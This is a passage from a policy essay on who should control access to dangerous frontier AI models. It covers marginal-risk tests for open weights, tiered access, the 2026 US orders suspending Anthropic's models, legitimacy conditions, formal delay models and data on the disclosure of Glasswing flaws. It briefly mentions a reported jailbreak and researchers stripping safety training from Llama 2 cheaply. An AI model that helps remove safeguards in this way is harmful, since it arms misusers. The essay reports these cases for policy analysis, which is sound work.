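| Proposed federal AI Risk Evaluation Act | Barely | Enforcement begins only when a company releases the system |

A regulator can buy and test a public product but may not know that an internal one exists. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear plants, where US inspectors work on site with live monitoring data. IAPS's *Scaling Securely* notes that companies run their strongest models internally for weeks before release, and the institute has proposed a single reporting standard to satisfy the European, Californian and New York rules. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (2026) that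 safeguards must cover risky uses of advanced models "behind closed doors" as well as public releases.

A developer that promises to cut off any recipient who breaks its rules may also be unable to keep that promise when the recipient is the US government. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes a presidential memorandum requiring that no company be able to disable an AI system on which US national security personnel depend.

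All this undermines the idea that withholding a model is enough to make it safe. It does not show that releasing the model would be safer, because the developer would still use it internally and attackers would have it too. It does support inspecting the company, whether or not the public gets the model.

### What does release add?

Advocates of openness need some way to tell which releases are dangerous. Kapoor and colleagues proposed judging a release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what people could already do with other models or older tools. A model that explains how a pathogen spreads adds little if Wikipedia explains it too. Their test has six steps:

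1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this harm happens already.
3. Establish what defences exist already.
4. Look for evidence that the release would add to the harm, given those defences.
5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

The answer depends heavily on which comparison the analyst chooses at step four. Suppose criminals using free tools commit 100 break-ins a year at clinics in a region, and that the number would rise to 120 if a company sold a hosted model with imperfect safeguards, or to 125 if it published the weights. Publication adds 25 break-ins compared with the free tools but only five compared with the hosted model. Kapoor and colleagues want analysts to make both comparisons, because people too readily assume that a closed release is safe.

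When they applied the test to seven earlier studies of misuse, they found the analysis incomplete in six. They also assessed two threats themselves. Open models, they found, had plainly worsened the problem of fake sexual images of real people, since someone with no skill could now produce them and developers could do little to stop it. They judged the added risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low. They knew of no case in which a criminal had successfully used an open model for such a search, and attackers had used scanning tools for years.

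Advocates should be careful about citing that second verdict today. It dates from February 2024, two years before Mythos Preview, and rests on the stated assumptions that defenders keep better access to the best tools, that they invest in using them, and that better models do not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. The third assumption now looks doubtful. Restricted release is meant to make the first true for chosen defenders, but it makes it less true for the rest.

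Comparing a model with what is already available remains a sensible test, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations still don't do this systematically. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats the added risk of open models over closed ones as unknown.

The marginal-risk test can also miss a large increase in risk when developers apply it one after another, because each release may add only a little. In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons, and leading open Chinese models did about as well. By the marginal-risk test, the release added little risk.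 But the next developer could say the same of a slightly better model, and so could the one after that.

### Casual misusers and permanent copies

Critics of open release object that it helps the wrong people most. Before Mythos, a bored teenager could not find the software flaws that intelligence services had long been able to find. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a broad expert consensus that future models will very likely give significant help to motivated people of average skill, in fields from cyberattacks to new pathogens. The fake images that Kapoor and colleagues studied show that this can happen.

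Advocates reply that unskilled defenders gain too: a clinic with a single overworked technician gets more from an automatic flaw-finder than a bank with a large security team does. This is true, but the technician has to close every serious hole, while a teenage attacker needs to find only one. Advocates also argue that safeguards work best against casual misusers, who are the least able to get around them. That is a good reason to offer a hosted model such as Fable 5 to everyone, but not to release open weights, because users can strip the safeguards out. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing.

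A mistaken release is also permanent, because nobody can recall published weights. The developer's safety tests become much less useful, since they covered the original model and not the thousands of altered versions that may follow. Özcan and colleagues say that open-weight models have "no undo button". They acknowledge that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of one, but think it reckless to wait for proof.

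One argument for open release is that open models will soon reach the same level anyway. Estimates put them six months to a year behind the best closed models, and on that basis the Stimson Center expected an open equivalent of Mythos by mid-2027. But a short lag doesn't justify immediate release, because a defender-first window is meant to use those months. A stronger argument is that the permanence of open release also protects users. No government order could have taken a downloaded model away from the defenders who lost Fable 5 in June. Delay also causes irreversible harm, because a clinic whose patients' records are stolen before the better tool arrives can't get them back from the thieves. Still, publishing can't be undone, and a developer that waits can publish next year, which favours waiting when the harm could be very large and the evidence is thin.

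### Between open and closed

Several proposals are meant to keep most of the benefits of openness while holding back the most dangerous models. Toh and Jain, of the SAFE AI Foundation, would sort models into three tiers and restrict access more as capability rises.

| Tier | Purpose | Who gets access | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI for Learning | Teaching and general literacy | Anyone, even anonymously | Open |
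| AI for Exploration | Research and development | Registered users, with stricter checks for stronger models | Open for weaker models; gated downloads or hosted access for stronger ones |
| Full-Scale Frontier AI | The most consequential work | Vetted organisations, with full records of use | Never public |

Regulators would score each model on its capability, its autonomy, the stakes of the field it works in, and its declared purpose and safety record. The highest score would decide the tier, so a developer couldn't avoid the top tier by calling a powerful model educational. The proposal agrees with advocates of openness that the benefits of open weights outweigh the risks for models of low capability, and that tiers will not prevent all misuse. It would also give auditors a right of access in the upper two tiers, which would address much of the complaint about scrutiny, but it would not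 allow any open models at the frontier.

Some research requires the model weights themselves, and gated downloads give a copy to researchers who prove their identity. Those copies can leak. Meta limited its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in early 2023, and within weeks copies were circulating on file-sharing networks. Checking identities tells a developer who received a copy, but the developer can't take back a copy that leaks, so gated downloads suit models whose leak would be tolerable.

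Özcan and colleagues would let developers release a model openly only once there is credible evidence that they can control its risks, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. They concede that solid evidence of the economic benefits of open models is also limited. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* is more favorable to openness. It would reserve the heaviest testing, outside audits and continuous monitoring for open models that surpass the best closed ones, and require much less of models well below them.

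That sliding scale goes wrong when the best closed models are themselves restricted. An open model somewhat weaker than Mythos 5.2 would count as behind the frontier and get lighter scrutiny, yet it could be far stronger than anything a criminal can obtain. Regulators should instead compare an open model with what attackers can actually use, as the marginal-risk test requires, and should not count a restricted model as available to attackers unless it has leaked.

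Someone also has to assign models to tiers. Toh and Jain observe that developers do this quickly but nobody verifies their judgement, and that legal thresholds are authoritative but slow and crude. They prefer independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, that would certify each model against published criteria. Anyone who accepts this has given up the idea that there should be no gatekeeper, and is now arguing about which public body it should be.

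## The case for government deciding under public law

If access has to be restricted, many people think a public body should decide who gets it, under rules that a legislature has approved and courts can enforce. Their main argument is that choosing who may defend themselves is a political decision, and that the people affected never authorised a company to make it. They can hold this view without believing that officials would choose better than Anthropic's staff.

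In June 2026 the US government began to make such decisions with very little law behind them. Its conduct since then has tested government control, but not yet control under public law.

### Who authorised the choice?

When Anthropic picked about fifty organisations for Project Glasswing, it decided which banks, utilities and software makers could search their own systems for holes first. The argument from legitimacy starts there:

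1. Choosing recipients settles who can protect themselves first and who carries the risk of waiting.
2. No technical fact settles who ought to come first, and reasonable people disagree about it.
3. A decision of that kind should come from a body that the people affected have authorised and can call to account.
4. A company is not such a body, and most of the people who have to wait are not even its customers.
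5. So a public body should make the choice.

A company that follows a simple rule, such as giving the model to credible defenders first, must still decide who counts as a credible defender. An American company will tend to think of the firms whose systems American consumers use, while a citizen of a smaller country might name her own government's cybersecurity agency. If two factions in a divided country both claim to be its government, and both want the model to protect the ministries, somebody has to decide which one to recognise, and engineers have no special skill at that.

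Philip Pettit argued in *Republicanism* (1997) that people are unfree whenever someone else can interfere with them at will, even if that person never does, as with a slave who has a kind master. In *Private Government* (2017), Elizabeth Anderson argued that many employers govern their workers much as a state would, without having to answer to them. On this view, Anthropic's right to withdraw access "in our sole discretion" is a problem because it is discretionary, however gently Anthropic uses it.

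The argument for government deciding is strongest while one company has the only model of its kind, because customers it refuses have no alternative. A company that declines to sell something isn't usually governing anyone. A locksmith, for example, doesn't need a mandate from voters to turn away a suspicious customer, who can try another locksmith. In April, though, nobody else was selling anything close to Mythos Preview. Such a lead may last only months, since OpenAI had a model nearly as good by May.

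A harder objection is that people in Kenya or Brazil never authorised a US agency either. The argument supports a national government's authority over its own residents, but gives everyone else much less reason to accept its decisions. A government that abuses this power can also do more damage than a company, because it also has prosecutors and tax inspectors. Anyone who wants the state to decide has to explain what would prevent such abuse.

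### What a legitimate decision would need

Suppose a public agency decides who gets access to a dangerous model, and it turns down a clinic. Five conditions would give the clinic good reason to accept the refusal, even if it disagreed.

- **Legal basis.** A statute gives the agency this power and sets its limits, so officials can't invent the power when it suits them.
- **Published criteria.** The clinic can tell in advance whether it qualifies, and outsiders can notice if the agency favours its friends.
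- **Reasons.** The agency explains the refusal, so the clinic can correct a mistake.
- **Appeal.** Someone other than the original official can change the decision.
- **Independent review.** A court, an inspector or a committee of the legislature examines the whole pattern of decisions, including those that nobody appealed.

Most of this is ordinary legal thinking. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the legal philosopher Lon Fuller tells the story of a king who fails to make law in eight ways, including keeping his rules secret and applying new rules to past actions. Fuller thought that a complete failure in any one of the eight would leave the king's subjects with no legal system, rather than a bad one.

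The conditions allow for secrecy and emergencies. An agency could publish what it tests for without publishing the test, as an examination board publishes the syllabus but keeps the questions secret. In an emergency, it could stop a release overnight and give its reasons the following week.

A company can meet some of the conditions by itself. Anthropic already tells applicants to its three-tier programme who is eligible and how long most decisions should take. But it can't give itself a legal mandate, and it can cancel any appeal process it sets up. It also can't bind its competitors, as a law could.

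### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs officials to develop a classified test of how well AI models can attack and defend computer systems, and to set a threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service, decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

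The order then asks for a voluntary framework under which developers could ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and work with the government to select those partners. Under Section 3(c), nothing in Section 3 authorises a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement.

The order does set one public priority that no company had been required to set. It directs the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. It provides no new money for this, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says it is unclear how the government would pay.

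The order is a weak source of legitimate authority. It contains no criteria for choosing trusted partners, and it ends with the usual clause that it creates no rights anyone can enforce against the government, so a hospital that isn't chosen can't rely on it in court. Just Security, a law and policy journal, noted that the order invokes no statute and that a mandatory permit scheme would need one. A voluntary scheme doesn't need a statute, provided that participation really is voluntary.

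*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, was more hopeful. It argued that although the order rules out mandatory licensing, it lays the groundwork for it, because any licensing system would need a government test for when a model has become dangerous.

### The letter of 12 June

Ten days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which led the company to switch both models off for everyone. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from access to the models, and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak.

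The letter was an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department's export office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, uses to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence. Commerce did not publish it. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the department had sent it (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026), and Bloomberg published the text on 16 June.

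According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a second letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 26 June exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees, as well as Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. For the next four days, some US operators of critical infrastructure could use Mythos 5, the more dangerous model, while the public still could not use the guarded one.

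Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports his conditions, citing a letter seen by Reuters. Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, to report malicious activity to the government, and to cooperate with it on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. These are sensible conditions, but one company agreed to them in private while its main products were switched off, and they don't bind its competitors.

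Commerce's power to send the letter is doubtful. Export law covers sending controlled technology abroad and releasing it to a foreigner inside the United States, which is called a "deemed export". Someone who uses Fable types a question and gets an answer, but never receives the model. The law firm Mayer Brown points out that the export office advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill now before Congress, would let the office regulate remote access, which suggests its sponsors think the office can't do so already.

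*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay from the Harvard Law Review, considers Commerce's best reply, which is that access may give away the technology because a foreign laboratory could copy a model's abilities by distillation. But a skilled programmer can also reconstruct much of a program's source code from its executable version, and the export rules do not treat handing over that version as a deemed export. The letter also relied on a rule about military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia, to bar foreigners of every nationality. The essay calls the directive's legal backing "novel and uncertain".

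### A request to OpenAI

The government restricted the next model, GPT-5.6, through a request rather than an order. OpenAI publicly acknowledged the request, which turned the launch into a limited preview. Altman had planned an open launch and began his announcement of the change with "Bad news", as quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch.

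OpenAI could in principle have refused, but two weeks earlier it had watched a competitor lose its best models overnight. In July, a member of the House Foreign Affairs Committee asked Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export office, whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler replied that companies now knew the office had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the June order. His answer makes it hard to call the scheme voluntary.

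Accounts of who picked the partners conflict. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) repeats CNBC's anonymously sourced report that the partner lists for Glasswing and OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, now needed government approval under a programme called Gold Eagle. Quartz (2026), also drawing on CNBC's reporting, described Gold Eagle as a clearinghouse with authority to decide which partners get new models. The White House said participation was voluntary.

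If the anonymous accounts are right, practice had gone well beyond what the order set out. The order creates a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. Under a separate clause, developers "collaborate" with the government in choosing trusted partners.

### The unpublished framework

The order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework. On 4 August the White House went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. Three people familiar with the discussions told Axios that the administration would not publish the framework, and the White House declined to comment (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

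Everything known about the framework's contents came from unnamed people. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. During the review of up to 30 days, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, log everyone who used it and limit its own employees' access. If that is accurate, the framework would partly close the gap in the regulation of internal use while the review lasted. Several officials would share the review, rather than one agency conducting it.

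The same sources said the framework leaves out open models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. The published order does not mention this large policy choice. If the sources are right, a developer whose model is too dangerous to sell without a review could avoid the review by publishing the weights. There may be a good reason for the exemption, perhaps free speech or the difficulty of enforcing anything against Chinese developers, but the public can't assess that reason without seeing it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, found that open-model companies disagreed about whether the exemption helped them. It spares them the review, but customers may come to prefer closed models that the government appears to have approved.

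The list of trusted partners was equally obscure. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* called membership possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) said it was unclear which models the framework covered, who had access to it, and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

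Measured against the five conditions, US practice looks like this:

| Condition | Order of 2 June | Letter of 12 June | Framework of August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Presidential order; cites no specific statute | Two export-control provisions, of doubtful reach | The June order |
| Published criteria | Classified threshold; none for partners | None | None |
| Reasons | Not required | No details in the letter | Unknown |
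| Appeal | Creates no enforceable rights | None described in the letter's published accounts; a customer sued | Unknown |
| Independent review | None; the NSA decides | No review by other departments | Unknown; several officials take part |

On 29 September Trump published an accord signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe it in *AISN #83* as a set of voluntary safety commitments. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that its four points centre on independent audits and internal controls, and that the US is sticking with self-regulation. The administration was more open about this accord than it was in August, but a refused applicant cannot enforce a moral commitment.

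### The government's defence

Officials have said little in defence of their actions, but they have a respectable case, because they had to act quickly and a private letter took effect the same day. Anthropic says hundreds of millions of people were using Fable 5. If it had contained a usable path to Mythos's hacking skills, holding a public consultation before acting would have been absurd.

Some secrecy is also justified. If the government published its threshold, a hostile intelligence service could learn which abilities the US can detect, and a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold. On the day Commerce lifted the controls, CIA Director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons, and few people expect the government to publish its assessments of nuclear weapons.

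Mayer Brown accepts that the public record gave a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that severely criticizes the administration, concedes that the administration's action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

Kessler told the committee that the letter rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He would neither confirm nor deny a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had complained to the White House first, but he said, "It wasn't based on a phone call." He said other departments had not reviewed the decision because is-informed letters don't require it. When a Republican member asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before paying for more enforcement, Kessler said he did not think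 more regulation "equates to more national security".

The argument from speed holds for the first few days, but it does not explain why the government still had not published its reasons when it lifted the controls 18 days later. The urgency is also a little puzzling, because Anthropic says the US government had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. New evidence may have turned up afterwards, but if so, the government could have described it in general terms.

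The argument for secrecy supports hiding the test and the threshold. It is a much weaker reason to hide the criteria for trusted partners, since a foreign spy would learn almost nothing from a rule that, say, water companies above a certain size may apply for access.

### Favouritism, retaliation and the missing statute

Critics of the June and August decisions came from both the left and the right. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Nolan's readers to expect a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's rules. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the order had set up involuntary preapproval in all but name from the start. PYMNTS quoted Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, complaining of "an opaque, almost vibes-based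 system". Khan blamed a lack of preparation, saying that officials who had dismissed the risks had not hired the experts they would need.

The Center for American Progress worries most about favouritism. Without public rules, it says, the administration could secretly name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and exclude the Democratic National Committee. It could also hold back one company's model while letting through a model from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. The center presents both cases as hypothetical.

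A more specific charge is that the administration was retaliating against Anthropic. The Defense Department had been in a legal and political fight with the company since February, and the administration had tried to have it designated a "supply chain risk". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggested that officials were not really that frightened of the model and saw a chance to hurt a company they disliked. The evidence for this is circumstantial. The administration also held back OpenAI's next model, and it restored Anthropic's within three weeks, which would be strange if its aim was to punish Anthropic. But retaliation could still explain why Anthropic received an order when OpenAI received only a request.

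The critics' best point is that nobody outside the administration can settle whether its motives were good, because it kept its reasons secret. Publishing those reasons would have helped expose bad motives or clear an honest government's name.

At the same July hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, made the legal complaint that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters to single companies, when it should be using transparent rules that apply equally to everyone. Companies can't plan around policy set in private letters to their competitors.

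The government has a conflict of interest, as a developer does. The NSA helps to protect US military networks, but it also breaks into foreign ones, so it has a use for unrepaired flaws. Under the order, the NSA decides which models are covered, and the government can have them for up to a month before the other defenders do. There is no evidence that the NSA has misused this position. But the standard that disqualifies Anthropic from making the final decision about its own models would also disqualify the NSA.

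### Proposals for a statutory process

Most of the critics accept that the government should be able to stop a dangerous release. On the day it lost its models, Anthropic said the government should have this power, provided it is exercised through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic has proposed an agency with power to forbid releases, which would provide such a process.

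Amodei went further in his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calling for a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training as well as risky releases. The law would therefore apply to a model before anyone had to decide who should have access to it.

The Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider giving the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model. Any use of it, or of older powers such as export controls, would come with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. Under these rules, Commerce could still have acted on the evening of 12 June, but it would have had to disclose the action, and Anthropic could have asked a judge to review the evidence.

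The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) focuses on a different fault, which is that the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. Nobody with the necessary expertise is in a position to catch a mistake. The federation proposes that independent assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the evaluations. These centres already have secure buildings and government contracts, and don't depend on developers for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency, would publish criteria for trusted partners based on the function an organisation performs. The independent check would take some extra time and money, which the federation thinks is manageable.

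Members of Congress have offered several bills and drafts:

- The FRONTIER Act, which Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, identifies as H.R. 9925, would create a civilian-led federal framework. Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor, told Fortune's readers that AI governance belongs in an agency "where it can be seen and questioned".
- The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).
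- A Senate draft described by Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. It would also override state AI laws.
- Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Republican and a Democrat, pressed congressional leaders in September for a vote on their own AI bill, as Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported.
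- The senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee has since published a framework for "catastrophic" AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

California and New York already require large developers to report on their safety practices. If the Senate draft replaced those rules with a federal blocking power, the public would be worse informed unless the draft also required reporting.

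Nearly all these proposals concern the power to stop a model. Only the federation's deals directly with choosing recipients, which is where the argument from legitimacy began. Court review of a ban doesn't help a clinic that the government has left off the list of partners. To protect the clinic, a statute would have to make the agency publish its criteria, give reasons for a refusal, and answer applications within a fixed time, as Anthropic already aims to do for most of the applications it receives. The statute would also have to allow an appeal to someone outside the agency who is cleared to read the secret parts of the file. This has a precedent, since US judges already examine classified evidence in private in some cases.

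## Whether holding a model back protects people

Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government all justify restricting access by saying it gives defenders time. If it gives them no useful time, it only grants a privilege to the recipients, however fairly they are chosen. Restriction also makes most defenders wait. It can still protect people if it delays attackers for longer than defenders, if it keeps out large numbers of unskilled attackers altogether, or if the few defenders with early access repair enough software for everyone else.

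### Two searches for a substitute

In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) uses a short mathematical model to compare these delays. Suppose a developer withholds a dangerous AI model, and everyone without it looks for something nearly as good. Skilled attackers, such as a state agency or a rich criminal gang, might steal a copy, train their own model on a hosted one's outputs, buy access through an intermediary or wait for a foreign rival's model. Dispersed defenders, such as volunteer programmers and small hospitals, have fewer options, since most of them won't steal and can't pay much.

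Commey assumes that each group finds a substitute at a constant rate, S a year for skilled attackers and D a year for dispersed defenders. This means a group that has searched for a year without success is as likely to find one in the next week as it was in its first week. The chance that skilled attackers still have nothing after t years is e^(−St), and their average wait is 1/S years. The rates for separate routes add up, so attackers who would get a stolen copy at a rate of 0.5 a year and a rival's model at 0.45 a year have an S of 0.95.

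The paper's baseline is S = 0.95 and D = 0.70, which gives average waits of about 1.05 years for attackers and 1.43 years for defenders. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

To compare the groups over the long run, Commey adds up the time each can expect to spend with the ability, counting later years for less. With a discount rate r, a group that finds substitutes at rate x can expect

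x / (r(x + r))

discounted years. This always rises with x, so restriction gives skilled attackers more time with the ability than defenders exactly when S is greater than D. At the baseline, with r = 0.35, attackers get 2.09 discounted years and defenders 1.90, a gap of a little over two months. That is only an average, and defenders would still find a substitute first in about 42% of cases.

The mathematics is elementary, as Commey says, but it helps prevent the common mistake of asking how long a restriction delays attackers without asking how long it delays everyone else.

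### What a release would add after a year

If the developer released the model, everyone would have it at once. A group gains from this only to the extent that it would otherwise still be without a substitute. Counting the full ability as 1, and supposing that it is equally useful to everyone, the baseline gives these figures after one year:

| Group | Rate of finding a substitute | Chance of having one after a year | What release adds |
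|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled attackers | 0.95 | 61% | 0.39 |
| Dispersed defenders | 0.70 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Casual attackers | Near zero | Near zero | Nearly 1 |

Release adds more for defenders than for skilled attackers, because more of those attackers would have found a substitute anyway. But it adds most for casual attackers, who have almost no substitute. By the crudest count, the two kinds of attacker together gain about 1.39 units of ability and defenders gain 0.50. Release would then do more good than harm only if a unit of ability did about 2.8 times as much good in a defender's hands as it did harm in an attacker's. It might, because a repair to widely used software reaches far more people than a casual attacker usually does.

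Release can also help skilled attackers more than defenders. If defenders found substitutes quickly (D = 1.5) and skilled attackers found them slowly (S = 0.2), release would add 0.82 for the attackers and 0.22 for the defenders.

Commey then compares four policies: permanent control, a defender-first window followed by open release, immediate open weights with safeguards, and immediate open weights with few or no safeguards. In the baseline case, a window of 1.72 years does slightly better than immediate release with safeguards. That length deserves little weight because it is close to the two-year maximum the calculation allowed.

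When Commey tried 2,048 combinations of values, open weights with safeguards did best in 44% of them, the window in 31%, permanent control in 18% and open weights with few safeguards in 7%. These percentages don't show that open release is usually best, because they depend heavily on which values Commey chose to try. Permanent control did best 8% of the time with narrower ranges and 32% with wider ones. The paper's more durable finding is that the everyday benefits of access, and the chance that a controlled system fails badly, affect the ranking at least as much as the speed of substitution does.

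### The race to deploy a repair

A Glasswing recipient could use the model from the first day, but this made nobody safer until someone fixed a flaw and installed the fix. Suppose a defender deploys protection at a rate of m per year, and the public gets the model after T years. The head start works only if the defender finishes before the public gets the model and before attackers find a substitute for it.

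The chance that the defender finishes in a short interval dt around time t is m e^(−mt) dt. The chance that the attackers still have nothing at that moment is e^(−St). Multiplying the two and adding up over the whole window gives

∫₀ᵀ m e^(−mt) e^(−St) dt = m/(m + S) × (1 − e^(−(m+S)T)).

The fraction m/(m + S) is the defender's chance of winning a race with no deadline. The part in brackets is the chance that the defender or an attacker finishes before the window closes.

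Commey leaves out leaks from the recipients. A leak is another way for attackers to get the model, so its rate adds to S. The table uses S = 0.95 and a half-year window, then adds a leak rate of 1 a year, which implies a 39% chance of a leak within the window. All the values are illustrative.

| Deployment rate m | Average time to deploy | Chance of success | With a leak rate of 1 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
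| 4 | 3 months | 74% | 64% |
| 2.5 (the paper's baseline) | About 5 months | 60% | 50% |
| 1 | 1 year | 32% | 26% |

Unauthorised people gained access to Mythos Preview in 2026, so the calculation should include leaks. The last column is slightly too pessimistic for hosted access, though, because a provider can disable a stolen login.

Slow defenders fail mainly because they run out of time. At m = 1, about 61% of them haven't finished their repairs when the six-month head start ends, whatever the attackers do. Doubling the head start to a year raises their chance of success from 32% to 44%, while helping them deploy four times as fast raises it to 74%. A developer that wants the head start to matter would therefore do better to pay for repairs than to hold the model back for longer.

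The weakest assumption is that the rates are constant. A rival laboratory needs months to train a model, so attackers waiting for one are unlikely to get it in the first few weeks. If no substitute could arrive within the half-year, the success rates would be 86% at m = 4 and 39% at m = 1. Theft fits a constant rate better, because it can happen on any day.

The calculation also treats the two searches as independent, but one open-weight release can end both, since attackers and defenders can download it at the same time. They may not be able to use it equally soon, though. Moonshot, a Chinese company, recommended running its Kimi K3 model on at least 64 specialised chips, which a state agency could obtain but most hospitals could not.

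### What the Glasswing companies found

Mosk has done the most thorough study of what recipients achieved with their head start. It uses 177,104 publicly disclosed flaws from January 2024 to October 2026, nearly all of which have a CVE number, the standard identifier in a shared international list. The recipients are the twelve launch partners (including Anthropic) and IBM, which joined in May. Mosk compares them with 267 Chinese companies, which Anthropic's terms barred throughout, over the six months before and after the launch.

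The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change at the comparison companies from the change at the Glasswing companies over the same months. The remainder is the estimate of the model's effect. This is sound only if disclosures in both groups would otherwise have grown in the same proportion. They had moved roughly together before early 2026, and when Mosk ran the analysis as if the launch had happened a year earlier, he correctly found no effect.

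The Glasswing companies' disclosures rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese companies', or roughly 36 extra flaws per company each month. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose by about 150%, so the companies weren't inflating the total with minor flaws. The median delay between reserving a CVE number and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22, so they weren't clearing out old reports either.

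The rise was much smaller, about 40%, relative to a second group of 26 large companies outside China, such as Oracle, Adobe and Intel, and the standard test leaves some doubt that it was above zero. Two things may have held that figure down. The comparison covers only the first two months after the launch, and the effect grew later. It stops in May because Anthropic widened access in June, and some of the 26 may have joined then. Some may also have been among the unnamed organisations that had the model from April. In a May update, Anthropic gave Oracle as an example of a company finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Oracle's disclosures rose from about 28 a month to 67 in April and May.

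Who found the flaws also suggests that the 120% is too high. Before it had access, the average Glasswing company published about four flaws a month that its own staff had found, and afterwards it published 32. That eightfold rise is the clearest sign that the model worked, but it accounts for only about a third of the total increase. Reports from outsiders roughly tripled, mostly from people whom no vendor had credited in 2024, and Mosk says that independent researchers had no access to Mythos Preview. Many of these newcomers presumably used public AI models, which were also improving. If they prefer to search American products, perhaps because the rewards are better, some of the rise would have happened without Project Glasswing.

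Access to Mythos Preview therefore very probably helped large companies find many more serious flaws in their own software. The size of the increase is uncertain, and 40% and 120% are both defensible estimates.

### Repairs kept pace, as far as anyone can see

Finding flaws helps only if somebody fixes them. Mosk measured how long fixes took, using reports from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes outside researchers' findings to vendors and records when it does. The Glasswing companies took no longer than before to fix these flaws, and the estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. The teams that maintain versions of Linux had no access to the model, but their median time to ship a fix for a Glasswing company's flaw stayed at one day.

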